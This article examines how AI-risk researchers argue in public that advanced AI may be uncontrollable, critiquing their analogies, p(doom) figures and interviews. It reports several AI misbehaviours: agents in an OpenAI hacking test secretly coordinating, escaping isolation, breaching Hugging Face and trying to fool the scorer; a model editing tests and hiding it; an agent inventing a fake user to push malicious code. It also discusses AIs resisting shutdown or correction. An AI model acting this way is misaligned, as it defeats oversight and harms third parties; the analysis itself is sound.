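# How AI Risk Researchers Speak to the Public: Podcasts, Mass Media and the Case That Advanced AI Cannot Be Controlled

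## Who warns the public about uncontrollable AI, and where

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or another existential catastrophe, such as one that leaves people alive but permanently powerless. Daniel Filan, on the *About* page of his podcast on the subject, describes an existential catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Since 2023, some AI researchers have warned of such a catastrophe on podcasts and television, and in newspapers, books and online videos.

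The researchers warn about superintelligence, an AI system better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. They fear loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. "Uncontrollable AI" refers to such a system. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and it matters here because nobody could stop an uncontrollable system from pursuing something else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, described the difficulty to a Toronto audience in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

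### The speakers

Two of the best-known pessimists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Team* page lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as co-founder and Nate Soares as president. Yudkowsky helped found the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research will advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis is more qualified than its title. According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, it concerns superintelligence built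 "using anything remotely like current techniques".

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than anyone else in this group. According to the university's *Q&A* (2024), he coined the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication and believes that nobody can control artificial superintelligence. On Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he said it had taken him almost a decade to reach this conclusion. He called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence but would still allow narrow tools that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold.

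Hinton has the most scientific prestige. He left Google in 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, which he said he couldn't do "as long as I'm paid by Google" (Fortune, 2023). His claim is more modest than Yampolskiy's. He says that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and he wants government to require independent testing of AI models. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

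Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Fortune quoted, that machines far smarter than people are dangerous if they "have their own preservation goals". Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the research. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the report's 2026 edition judged today's systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. The two views are consistent because Bengio's warning is about systems that do not exist yet.

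Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, attributes the risk to how engineers specify goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist correction, and that engineers should build machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks. In October 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can control it.

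Journalists and opponents tend to call all the people who give these warnings "doomers", meaning people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. The label is often hostile, though some people adopt it for themselves. It is even applied to people who build AI. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, wrote of "Doomer Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

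### Impossible, or not yet possible

Listeners who hear that superintelligence cannot be controlled may think that no method of control could ever exist, or only that nobody has found one. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky on this ambiguity. Yudkowsky wrote that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever used it in the second sense. He also objected to people who declare safe AI impossible in theory. Such a claim covers every mind that anyone might ever design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

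MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of the problem changes drastically, but it would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. This position fits the weaker claim, that people don't yet know how to control such AI. Yampolskiy wants a ban with no end date, which makes sense only if the stronger claim is true, that such AI can never be controlled.

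In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and requires complete safety, arguing that where existential risk is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". He grants that developers can make AI safer. He also puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, because computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in it, and nobody has shown that this one is. That is a fair complaint about the field, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy writes that the control problem "is not solvable", then a page or so later that its status is unknown "with any degree of confidence".

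On Hagens's podcast, Yampolskiy compared a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a mistake, through every upgrade and attack. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, whereas Yampolskiy's premise that complex software always has faults is a generalisation from experience. It is a good generalisation, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether every fault in a superintelligence would be fatal.

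Public figures for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, measure different things. Axios collected several, including 99.99% for Yampolskiy, 10% to 20% for Hinton and 10% to 25% for Amodei. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The conditions also differ. Yampolskiy told Hagens that his figure assumes somebody builds general superintelligence, and that the exact number of nines is not meaningful because he uses the figure to mean "impossible". Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

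### The outlets

Yampolskiy could explain his figure because he had most of an hour. In a news article, the same figure appears as one line in a list. Long podcasts give a speaker time to define terms, and the host can ask for an example or return to an answer that made no sense. However, they reach only people who choose to listen and keep listening.

A television interview reaches people who never went looking for the subject, but it has time for only a vivid comparison or two and little of the reasoning behind them. Kennedy's piece on her interview with Hinton for Britain's Channel 4 News leads with an AI "Chernobyl" and "alien beings". Some broadcasters now publish both a short version and the full interview. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, a short written piece from 2025, points readers to the full interview.

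Writers choose every word of an opinion piece, so they can use one to ask for something precise. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs (the computing jobs that produce a new AI model), under an enforceable international agreement. According to MIRI, the piece was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The magazine's version left out some of what he wanted to say, and a copy on the web forum LessWrong includes several clarifications.

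A book has room for the whole argument and for replies to objections, but most people who hear of a book never read it, so its publicity may matter as much as its text. Within days of their book's publication in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had appeared live on CNN, ABC News Live and Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. Online video is the most varied category, and includes recorded podcasts, short explainers, a brief TED talk by Yudkowsky that MIRI recommended to newcomers, and the documentary *The AI Doc*, which MIRI promoted on its website.

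### From specialist forums to the Senate

Before 2023 the discussion stayed mostly among specialists. They argued on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and in December 2020 Filan launched a podcast on which he interviewed researchers about their papers. MIRI aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the audience for these warnings changed within months. Yudkowsky gave an interview to *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast, in February 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed. Yudkowsky did not, and he said in his TIME piece that the letter asked for too little. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released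 a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement committed nobody to any particular action, which is probably part of why company heads could sign it.

MIRI's staff had expected a worse reception, but in these months they saw a shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. At a Senate forum later that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom), and MIRI's chief executive wrote that nobody at the institute would have predicted this in January. These impressions come from people who were in the room, and they are better evidence about politicians and journalists than about the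 public. Even so, MIRI acted on them by putting policy and communications ahead of research. The 2025 book was the largest product of that decision.

In July 2026, researchers who warn the public about uncontrollable AI gained a real incident to cite. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet through weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.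 Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as a genuine solution. The scorer did not actually run the check they were trying to get around. OpenAI began to stop the runs on 19 July, after a security alert.

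OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed the company's own failures. OpenAI's account supports this, since a team there had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board. The incident is good evidence that agents can get out of a test environment and do serious damage that no human directed. It is weaker evidence for a full loss of control, because OpenAI's staff ended it and the agents were running with reduced safeguards on a test in which their task was to hack.

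The speakers leave some of this out when they retell the story. According to Ma, Hinton presents it as agents conspiring to deceive human researchers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; the tampering was mostly an attempt to fool the scorer. Yampolskiy told Hagens that thousands of agents had collaborated for four months, but OpenAI's timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July, a little under ten weeks. The number of agents is harder to check, because Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at the week of 7 to 13 July and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

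Warnings became more frequent in the autumn. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. On the 16th Hinton addressed a closed briefing for senators, then told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In November Hinton shared the stage in Toronto with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano described a British government safety test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. Field reported that Christiano told the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

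## The argument step by step, and where listeners lose it

Speakers differ over how likely an AI catastrophe is, but most describe the same route to it. MIRI's *The Problem* is a written version for newcomers, which MIRI posted on its website in February 2025, some months before the book came out. Soares gave the host Spencer Greenberg a spoken version in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). In outline:

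1. AI may come to exceed people at nearly everything.
2. Developers train AI systems and do not write them line by line, so nobody chooses their goals precisely.
3. A system with almost any goal does better if it gains resources and avoids shutdown.
4. If a superior system has the wrong goals, people may get no second try.
5. People lose control of the system, and may die.

Philosophers have examined the middle of this argument as "the Problem of Power-Seeking". According to Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, its conclusion follows only "under certain assumptions". Those assumptions are easy to lose in conversation. The journalist Claire Berlinski told her guest Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube debate show about AI risk, that she wanted a version short enough that "the light goes on", because people "have a lot of trouble getting this argument" (Shapira,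 in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*).

### More capable than people

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and played better than any person within three days. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution could not enlarge human brains as easily, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

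For a lay audience, speakers often shorten the argument to what Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. Russell asks whether humanity could keep its "supremacy and autonomy" among machines far more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy quotes a version about tigers, and someone at Berlinski's symposium asked how things had gone for the orangutans.

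Many listeners take "more intelligent" to mean "conscious". They doubt that a computer could be conscious, so they stop following the argument. Soares says this is one of the big misconceptions he meets. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections with short replies, Yampolskiy (2021) answers that the risk does not depend on whether a system has experiences. For example, Stockfish, the strongest chess program, beats every human player, and nobody supposes that it is conscious.

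The word "intelligence" causes more serious trouble. A system can be far ahead of people in one skill and behind in another. MIRI accepts this for weaker systems, and Soares told Greenberg he had not expected a program as general as ChatGPT to remain so limited. Go is also an easy case, because its rules are fixed and a program can play against itself as often as needed, whereas new medicines and machines need slow tests in the physical world. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster. Yet *The Problem* also claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One reader of the LessWrong copy called such phrases "rhetorically bombastic". The criticism is fair, since chess programs took about four decades to get from their first complete games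 to beating the world champion.

None of this rules out superintelligence, but the gorilla comparison also leaves out the part AI developers have in deciding what their systems pursue, since gorillas had no part in deciding what people would want. Everitt and Hutter, two researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes, call this humanity's "one key advantage". The pessimists reply that developers don't really have this advantage.

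### Grown, not built

Soares says that developers grow AI systems like organisms. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its output scores well. Nobody chooses those numbers, and nobody can tell what they do by looking at them. In a television interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton compared writing the learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution". So when a model tries to escape in a laboratory test, nobody can find the responsible line of code and switch it off. Soares gives Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, as an example of a clumsy repair. He says Musk tried to make Grok less "woke" by retraining it a little, and it began calling itself Mecha-Hitler.

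Listeners easily turn this into the story of a genie who grants a careless wish too literally. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, a 2026 explainer from Tom's Guide, tells it that way, describing a system that gets very good at "the wrong interpretation of what it was told to do" and calling this idea central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI recognises the danger and calls the problem of picking the right goal outer alignment. But it puts more weight on inner alignment, the problem of getting any particular goal into a system at all, and says developers are nowhere near being able to "make wishes". Listeners who have heard only the genie story will suggest wording the wish more carefully, which does nothing for inner alignment.

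Soares uses human evolution to explain how training could produce a goal nobody wanted. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that kept them healthy in their original surroundings. People later invented junk food and birth control.

Greenberg objected that each new GPT model had been easier to control than the last. Soares answered that this settles nothing, because a model that shares human aims and one whose odd aims merely overlap with them in training would both behave well. He gives more weight to the failures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 would edit the tests for a programming task to make them easier to pass, apologise when a user caught it, then do it again and hide it better. The example is telling, but if Soares counts bad behaviour as evidence of strange drives, he must count a decline in it as at least slight evidence against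 them, unless the models are only getting better at hiding it.

Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another, but not how often this happens. Unlike natural selection, developers can examine a model, test it and retrain it, and MIRI admits that AI training is "much less random than natural selection". People have also bred wolves into dogs, which have fairly dependable temperaments. Soares uses the same example for the opposite purpose, pointing out that people cared about wolves a little and changed them into something they liked better. Not knowing how a mind works is a reason to doubt that its goals are right, but it takes more argument to conclude that they are wrong.

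### Coffee, ants and the Terminator

The speakers think a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to get in people's way. They base this on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually do better at whatever it is trying to achieve if it has more resources and keeps running. Yudkowsky and Soares summarized this on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." MIRI applies the same reasoning to attempts to correct a system. If a system is trying to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. So is a developer who wants to give the system a new goal, because the ball might then never reach the top.

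At this point many listeners think the speakers are describing a malicious AI. Tom's Guide calls this the biggest misconception and adds that many people can't picture a chatbot killing anyone. Yampolskiy suspects many researchers of a related "Terminator-aversion", a habit of associating every mention of AI risk with Hollywood films. The speakers answer by comparing AI to road builders who destroy an anthill in their way without hating ants. Soares's version has ants under skyscrapers, and MIRI's has crabgrass on a construction site.

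The anthill example illustrates well that harm doesn't require hatred, but it gives no reason to expect AI systems to be indifferent to people. The ants did not train the road crew, and nobody asked the crew to look after them. Anyone who thinks training gives AI systems some regard for people will therefore reject the comparison. Soares replies that a little regard wouldn't save anyone, because happy, healthy people are almost never the best solution to a problem a system might be working on.

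LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects instrumental convergence. In remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that evolution built the desire for control into people and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He adds that engineers would have to be extremely talented to make a robot that destroys everything between it and the coffee, yet too careless to add obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy replies that, according to published research, such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons without anyone programming them in. This answers the point about evolution but not the one about safeguards. Soares has a better answer on safeguards. He and his colleagues looked for a simple mathematical model of an AI that would let people correct its aims, and they found flaws in every proposal. Because the group was small, its failure is modest evidence that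 the problem is hard.

The argument also assumes that the system pursues its goals persistently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), puts this first in her outline of the premises and gives economic value as one reason to expect it. Greenberg pointed out that people often decide they have enough. Soares replied that they then move on to wanting something else, that most would want far more if a genie offered it, and that nobody profits from a lazy AI. His last point is the strongest, because companies do want agents that keep working when they meet an obstacle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern. But it's much less clear that commercial pressure favours limitless ambition as well as persistence, since an agent can work on a task for a week and stop when it's finished.

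### "Why can't we just unplug it?"

Greenberg put this question to Soares, who agreed that people could shut down a whole data centre. He said the world would be safer if every data centre had an off switch, and MIRI asks governments to build something similar. He worries about a system clever enough to foresee the switch. It would behave well until people could no longer stop it, and by then it might have put smaller versions of itself on other computers. Yampolskiy points to computer viruses, which nobody can simply turn off. He tells people who think an AI without a body is harmless that it could hire helpers, spend digital currency or use DNA synthesis.

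The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks, because a virus can run on almost any machine while the most capable AI models need specialised hardware. OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so "unplug it" is a reasonable answer for agents like those. The dispute is about a system that knows it can be shut down and can hide every reason for shutting it down.

Concealment is also why the speakers say people may get no second try. Developers now improve AI by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI argues that a system with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has the chance, so good behaviour in tests proves little. Soares compares this to choosing a dictator by putting the candidate in charge of a mock village for a week. Everyone knows the week is a test, so a future tyrant would pass it. Shapira instead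 uses the example of a first rocket launch by people who have barely mastered rocketry. It shows that complicated things often fail the first time, but it doesn't illustrate a failure that nobody survives, because real engineers blew up many rockets and then built better ones.

Developers will probably build many systems between a harmless one and an unstoppable one, and they can learn from each. Soares doesn't insist that superintelligence will arrive on a single day, and he told Greenberg that runaway self-improvement is "not central at all" to his thesis. MIRI answers that many problems won't appear until a system is strong enough to be dangerous. So the disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and none of these analogies can settle it.

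### From losing control to dying

People could lose control of AI and still survive. Yampolskiy writes that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. MIRI gives three reasons to expect that people would also die. The system could use the air, water and sunlight that people need to live. It might kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or its fast-growing industry might produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable.

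Some optimists answer with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. This is a fair reply, because Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, but horses are a poor illustration of extinction, because tens of millions of them are still alive. Many are alive because people are fond of them, so the argument again depends on whether training can make an AI system care about people.

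### Yampolskiy's stronger case

Soares told Greenberg that nothing in principle prevents people from making an AI that does good things. Yampolskiy disagrees, claiming that superintelligence would be unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. It would be unexplainable because a complete account of its decisions would be too complicated for people to follow, and an account they could follow would leave something out. It would be unpredictable because people cannot foresee the particular actions of something smarter than they are, even if they know its goal. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully explain and control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe.

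He illustrates the problem of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

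As the car makes more decisions itself, the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that either people or AI can be in charge, but that neither arrangement gives people both control and safety.

Yampolskiy's example of a car told to stop doesn't show that people can't have both safety and control. A car that pulls onto the shoulder gives its passenger a good deal of both, and he can dismiss it only by demanding perfect safety. His claims that advanced AI can't be explained or predicted don't establish that it can't be controlled either. Doctors gave anaesthetics for more than a century before they could explain how they worked. People who analyse their games with Stockfish can close the program even though they can't predict its moves. Yampolskiy also quotes a "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution, because somebody could copy a safe AI, remove the safeguards and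 spread the result. Such misuse is a serious worry, but developers might still be able to control the original. Christiano, whom he also quotes, thinks the lack of a solution so far is not very strong evidence that the problem is impossible.

### Predicting the end without the path

Unpredictability is also a problem for the pessimists, because if nobody can say what a superintelligence would do, it seems odd to be sure that people would die. The standard reply is that a beginner playing chess against Stockfish can't predict any of its moves but can safely predict losing. Russell, in a talk that MIRI quotes, asks his audience to imagine the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines make better moves than people. On Making Sense, Yudkowsky and Soares stated the general rule as "predict the facts that are easy to call".

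The reply is right that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, but that may not hold here. People trust Stockfish to win because it has won so many games, and there is no such record for a superintelligence. Chess also gives both sides equal forces, whereas people would start with nearly all the resources. A strong human player can beat the best programs when the program plays without its queen. Most important, a chess opponent is by definition trying to beat you, but listeners have not yet heard why an AI system would be an opponent at all.

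MIRI answers that most possible goals would be bad for people, so most of the "lottery tickets" lose. Not knowing the outcome doesn't make the odds even. That is correct, but a lottery draws at random, while developers select for systems that understand and do what people mean. Yampolskiy, answering a similar objection, says that being better at this than rival products doesn't make a system good at it, and that most software is bad. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many of the possible outcomes are bad.

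Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, who says that such scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and collapse if any one of them fails. MIRI points out that a superintelligence could try many methods of takeover at once and would need only one to work. MIRI is right that having more methods raises the risk. Shermer's point holds for the argument's premises, which must all be true, so each additional doubt about them lowers the estimated risk.

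### What a p(doom) figure measures

The difference between "if anyone builds it" and "it will happen" matters most when speakers give a number. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and a 90% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The 90% is a conditional probability. Her overall, unconditional probability that superintelligence will kill everyone is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, or 54%. A headline writer could call either number her p(doom), and readers would have no way to tell which one it was.

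Public estimates of AI risk come with different kinds of conditions. MIRI puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. According to Tom's Guide, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a figure of more than 10% within the next decade, which excludes any later catastrophe. Shapira agreed with Berlinski that humanity is doomed "by default", then put his own figure at 50%. The two views are consistent if "by default" means that people carry on with only the knowledge they have today.

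Hinton has given two numbers for what sounds like the same risk. MIRI quotes him saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. Soares told Greenberg that Hinton lowers his personal figure partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. This is sensible for a forecaster, but it means that the higher number is based on his own view of the arguments, while the lower one also accounts for his colleagues' views.

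Low risk estimates also cause misunderstanding. Soares says people often think he is warning of a tiny risk that deserves attention because so much is at stake. He rejects that argument, but listeners may have heard it from someone else on his side. Yampolskiy made it in 2021, when he wrote that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against the sceptics.

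The two kinds of number also change for different reasons. If a treaty cut the invented researcher's estimate of the chance that anybody builds superintelligence from 60% to 20%, her overall figure would fall from 54% to 18%, but she would still think that building it had a 90% chance of killing everyone.

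## What happened in interviews, debates and opinion pieces

A podcast guest rarely gets to set out these steps in order. The host decides where to start, which answers to question and what to call the episode. Yudkowsky's appearances in spring 2023 show how much these choices matter, because within about two months he gave much the same argument to two cryptocurrency enthusiasts, a general interviewer, a well-prepared sceptic, a magazine and a conference audience.

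### Yudkowsky in the spring of 2023

The hosts of *Bankless* wanted to talk about ChatGPT and what would come after it, but Yudkowsky told them that AI was going to kill everyone. They raised few technical objections, and they released the episode under the title "We're All Gonna Die", with a warning that the conversation had sent them into an existential crisis. Their distress probably affected listeners as much as anything Yudkowsky said. It is evidence that two intelligent newcomers found the argument frightening, but they didn't know enough about the subject to test it.

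Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who interviews researchers and public figures, talked with Yudkowsky for more than three hours at the end of March and kept looking for reasons to hope. When Fridman asked for advice for young people, Yudkowsky said they should not expect a long life.

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a more technical audience, recorded a four-hour interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky the day after TIME published his article. Patel asked why anyone should call for a halt while AI systems weren't yet dangerous, since people might think the campaigners were crying wolf. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was claiming existing systems were dangerous. He favored calling for a halt already because he had heard that people outside the technology industry were open to it, didn't want to count on a better opportunity later, and expected a halt to become harder once people had built newer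 models into everything. He also said it was more than 50% likely that GPT-5 would not end the world. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the outcome fits his forecast, but this is little evidence of his skill at forecasting because most people would have put the figure much higher.

Patel then suggested that a model trained on human writing might end up with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not become Buffy. Patel thought a child was a better comparison, because children told to behave in a certain way often grow up that way. Yudkowsky answered that his own Orthodox Jewish upbringing had taught him to pretend. Patel pointed out that most people don't leave their religion, and asked whether training on human text at least made a good outcome more likely. Yudkowsky said it might make one "an order of magnitude likelier",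 but that the chance would still be 0%.

It's a good line, but it assumes what Patel was asking him to show. Multiplying the chance by ten leaves it tiny only if it was tiny to begin with. Patel came back to this a few minutes later, saying that a reason to be wary is not a reason to have no hope. A host with less time or less confidence in the subject would probably have moved on.

Patel advised listeners who wanted the crux of the conversation to skip to a stretch of about 70 minutes that began two hours and 35 minutes in. Anyone who gave up after an hour or two missed it. One listener found he learned Yudkowsky's views more efficiently from the interview than from the essays. Another was still unsure what Yudkowsky meant by augmenting humans, one of the few possible solutions he had offered, and wondered if it involved new drugs or higher productivity. Yudkowsky meant making people more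 intelligent so that they might solve alignment themselves.

The TED talk in April lasted about ten minutes, including questions from Chris Anderson, the head of TED. Yudkowsky had time for his conclusion, a reason or two, and a call for an international ban on large training runs. The talk is a much better introduction than the Patel interview for someone who has never heard the claim, but the interview is much better for someone who already has an objection.

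### The air strikes in TIME

Yudkowsky told Patel that the TIME article had no clever political purpose. He had thought governments were very unlikely to agree to a halt, but it seemed foolish to him not even to say what they should do.

The day after Time published Eliezer Yudkowsky's opinion piece on AI, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted its forecast at the White House press briefing that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, for a response. Some reporters laughed, and Jean-Pierre pointed to work the administration was already doing on AI. Doocy did not mention how governments would enforce the pause.

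Readers argued mostly about how Yudkowsky wanted to enforce the agreement. He wanted governments to track every sale of the specialised chips used to train AI systems. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of them, he wrote, other governments should fear the cluster more than a war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

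Sympathetic readers said that any serious treaty works this way, and that the countries that banned biological weapons might also use force against a government that made them if diplomacy and sanctions failed. Critics replied that a country that never signed an agreement hasn't broken it, so bombing its computers isn't enforcement in the usual sense. The critics read the passage correctly, because Yudkowsky explicitly wrote about countries outside the agreement. He proposed an air strike and accepted that it might lead to nuclear war, so anyone who accused him of proposing a nuclear attack overstated his position.

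The phrase "rogue datacenter" also caused confusion. One reader took it to mean a terrorist cell or a reckless company, while others assumed it meant China. The difference matters a great deal because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Defenders could point to Israel, which bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without setting off a wider war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

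Readers also disagreed about whether the risk from AI was large enough to justify the proposal. A critic who put it below 20% called the plan insane. Someone else answered that even a 15% risk of extinction ought to frighten people far more than nuclear war does. To judge the proposal, a government would also have to know how likely a strike was to start a nuclear war and how much it would reduce the danger from AI. Yudkowsky estimated neither in the article.

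People who already worried about AI risk disagreed about how outsiders would react to Yudkowsky's TIME article. Some expected it to alienate them. Others thought that people like their parents would find it alarming and fairly sensible, and one was encouraged by news that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. These were guesses, since none of them had surveyed TIME's readers.

### Ezra Klein's questions

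In October 2025, while promoting a book, Yudkowsky went on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. Klein, one of the mainstream commentators most sympathetic to worries about existential risk, raised an objection similar to Patel's. He asked why it wouldn't be enough that today's systems do roughly what people want most of the time and that developers can keep correcting them as they grow more capable.

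Several listeners who admire Yudkowsky were frustrated to hear him answer direct questions with analogies whose relevance they couldn't see, and one said that a friend, a fan of Klein's, had been lost throughout. Yudkowsky's answer to Klein is that nobody can retrain a system strong enough to resist retraining, but according to one listener they never really got to it. Yudkowsky also brought up a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to make the point that nobody had programmed it to do so. A listener remarked that most people telling this story would at least have mentioned that the boy died.

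Other listeners were kinder. One thought Yudkowsky did better than in similar earlier appearances until about halfway through, when Klein argued that alignment might turn out all right by default. Another blamed the format, because Yudkowsky's strongest interviews had been long ones in which he could fit an analogy to whatever the host didn't understand.

Length is part of the explanation, since Klein had only a fraction of Patel's four hours. But Yudkowsky's answers to Patel, which drew on Buffy and Orthodox Judaism, were no more direct. Unlike Klein, Patel could offer a rival analogy on the spot and try again when he disliked the reply. His audience had also chosen a technical show, whereas Klein's listeners expect a conversation about politics and ideas. The host, length, audience and subject matter all differed between 2023 and 2025, so it is impossible to tell from two interviews which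 mattered most. The complaints are also a poor guide to Klein's wider audience, because they came mostly from people who accept Yudkowsky's conclusion and were imagining how someone who doesn't would react.

### What hosts add

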